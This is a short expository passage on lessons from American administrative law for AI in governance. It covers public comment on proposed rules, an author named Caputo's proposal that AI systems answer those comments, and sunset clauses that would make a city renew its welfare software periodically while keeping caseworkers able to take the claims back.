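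American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and let the public comment before they adopt it. Caputo wants AI systems that take part in governance to consider and answer public comments too. Affected people often know things that experts don't, and they are more likely to accept a rule if they had a chance to influence it. Inviting comments would do little good if another AI summarised them and left out the unusual ones.

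Administrative law also shows how hard it can be to take power back. Congress can withdraw an agency's authority, but that takes a new law, which the president can veto. Some laws avoid this with a sunset clause, which ends the authority on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. A city could adopt its welfare software for three years at a time, so that those who want to keep it have to show that it works. But the council could refuse to renew it only if the city still had enough caseworkers to take over the claims.
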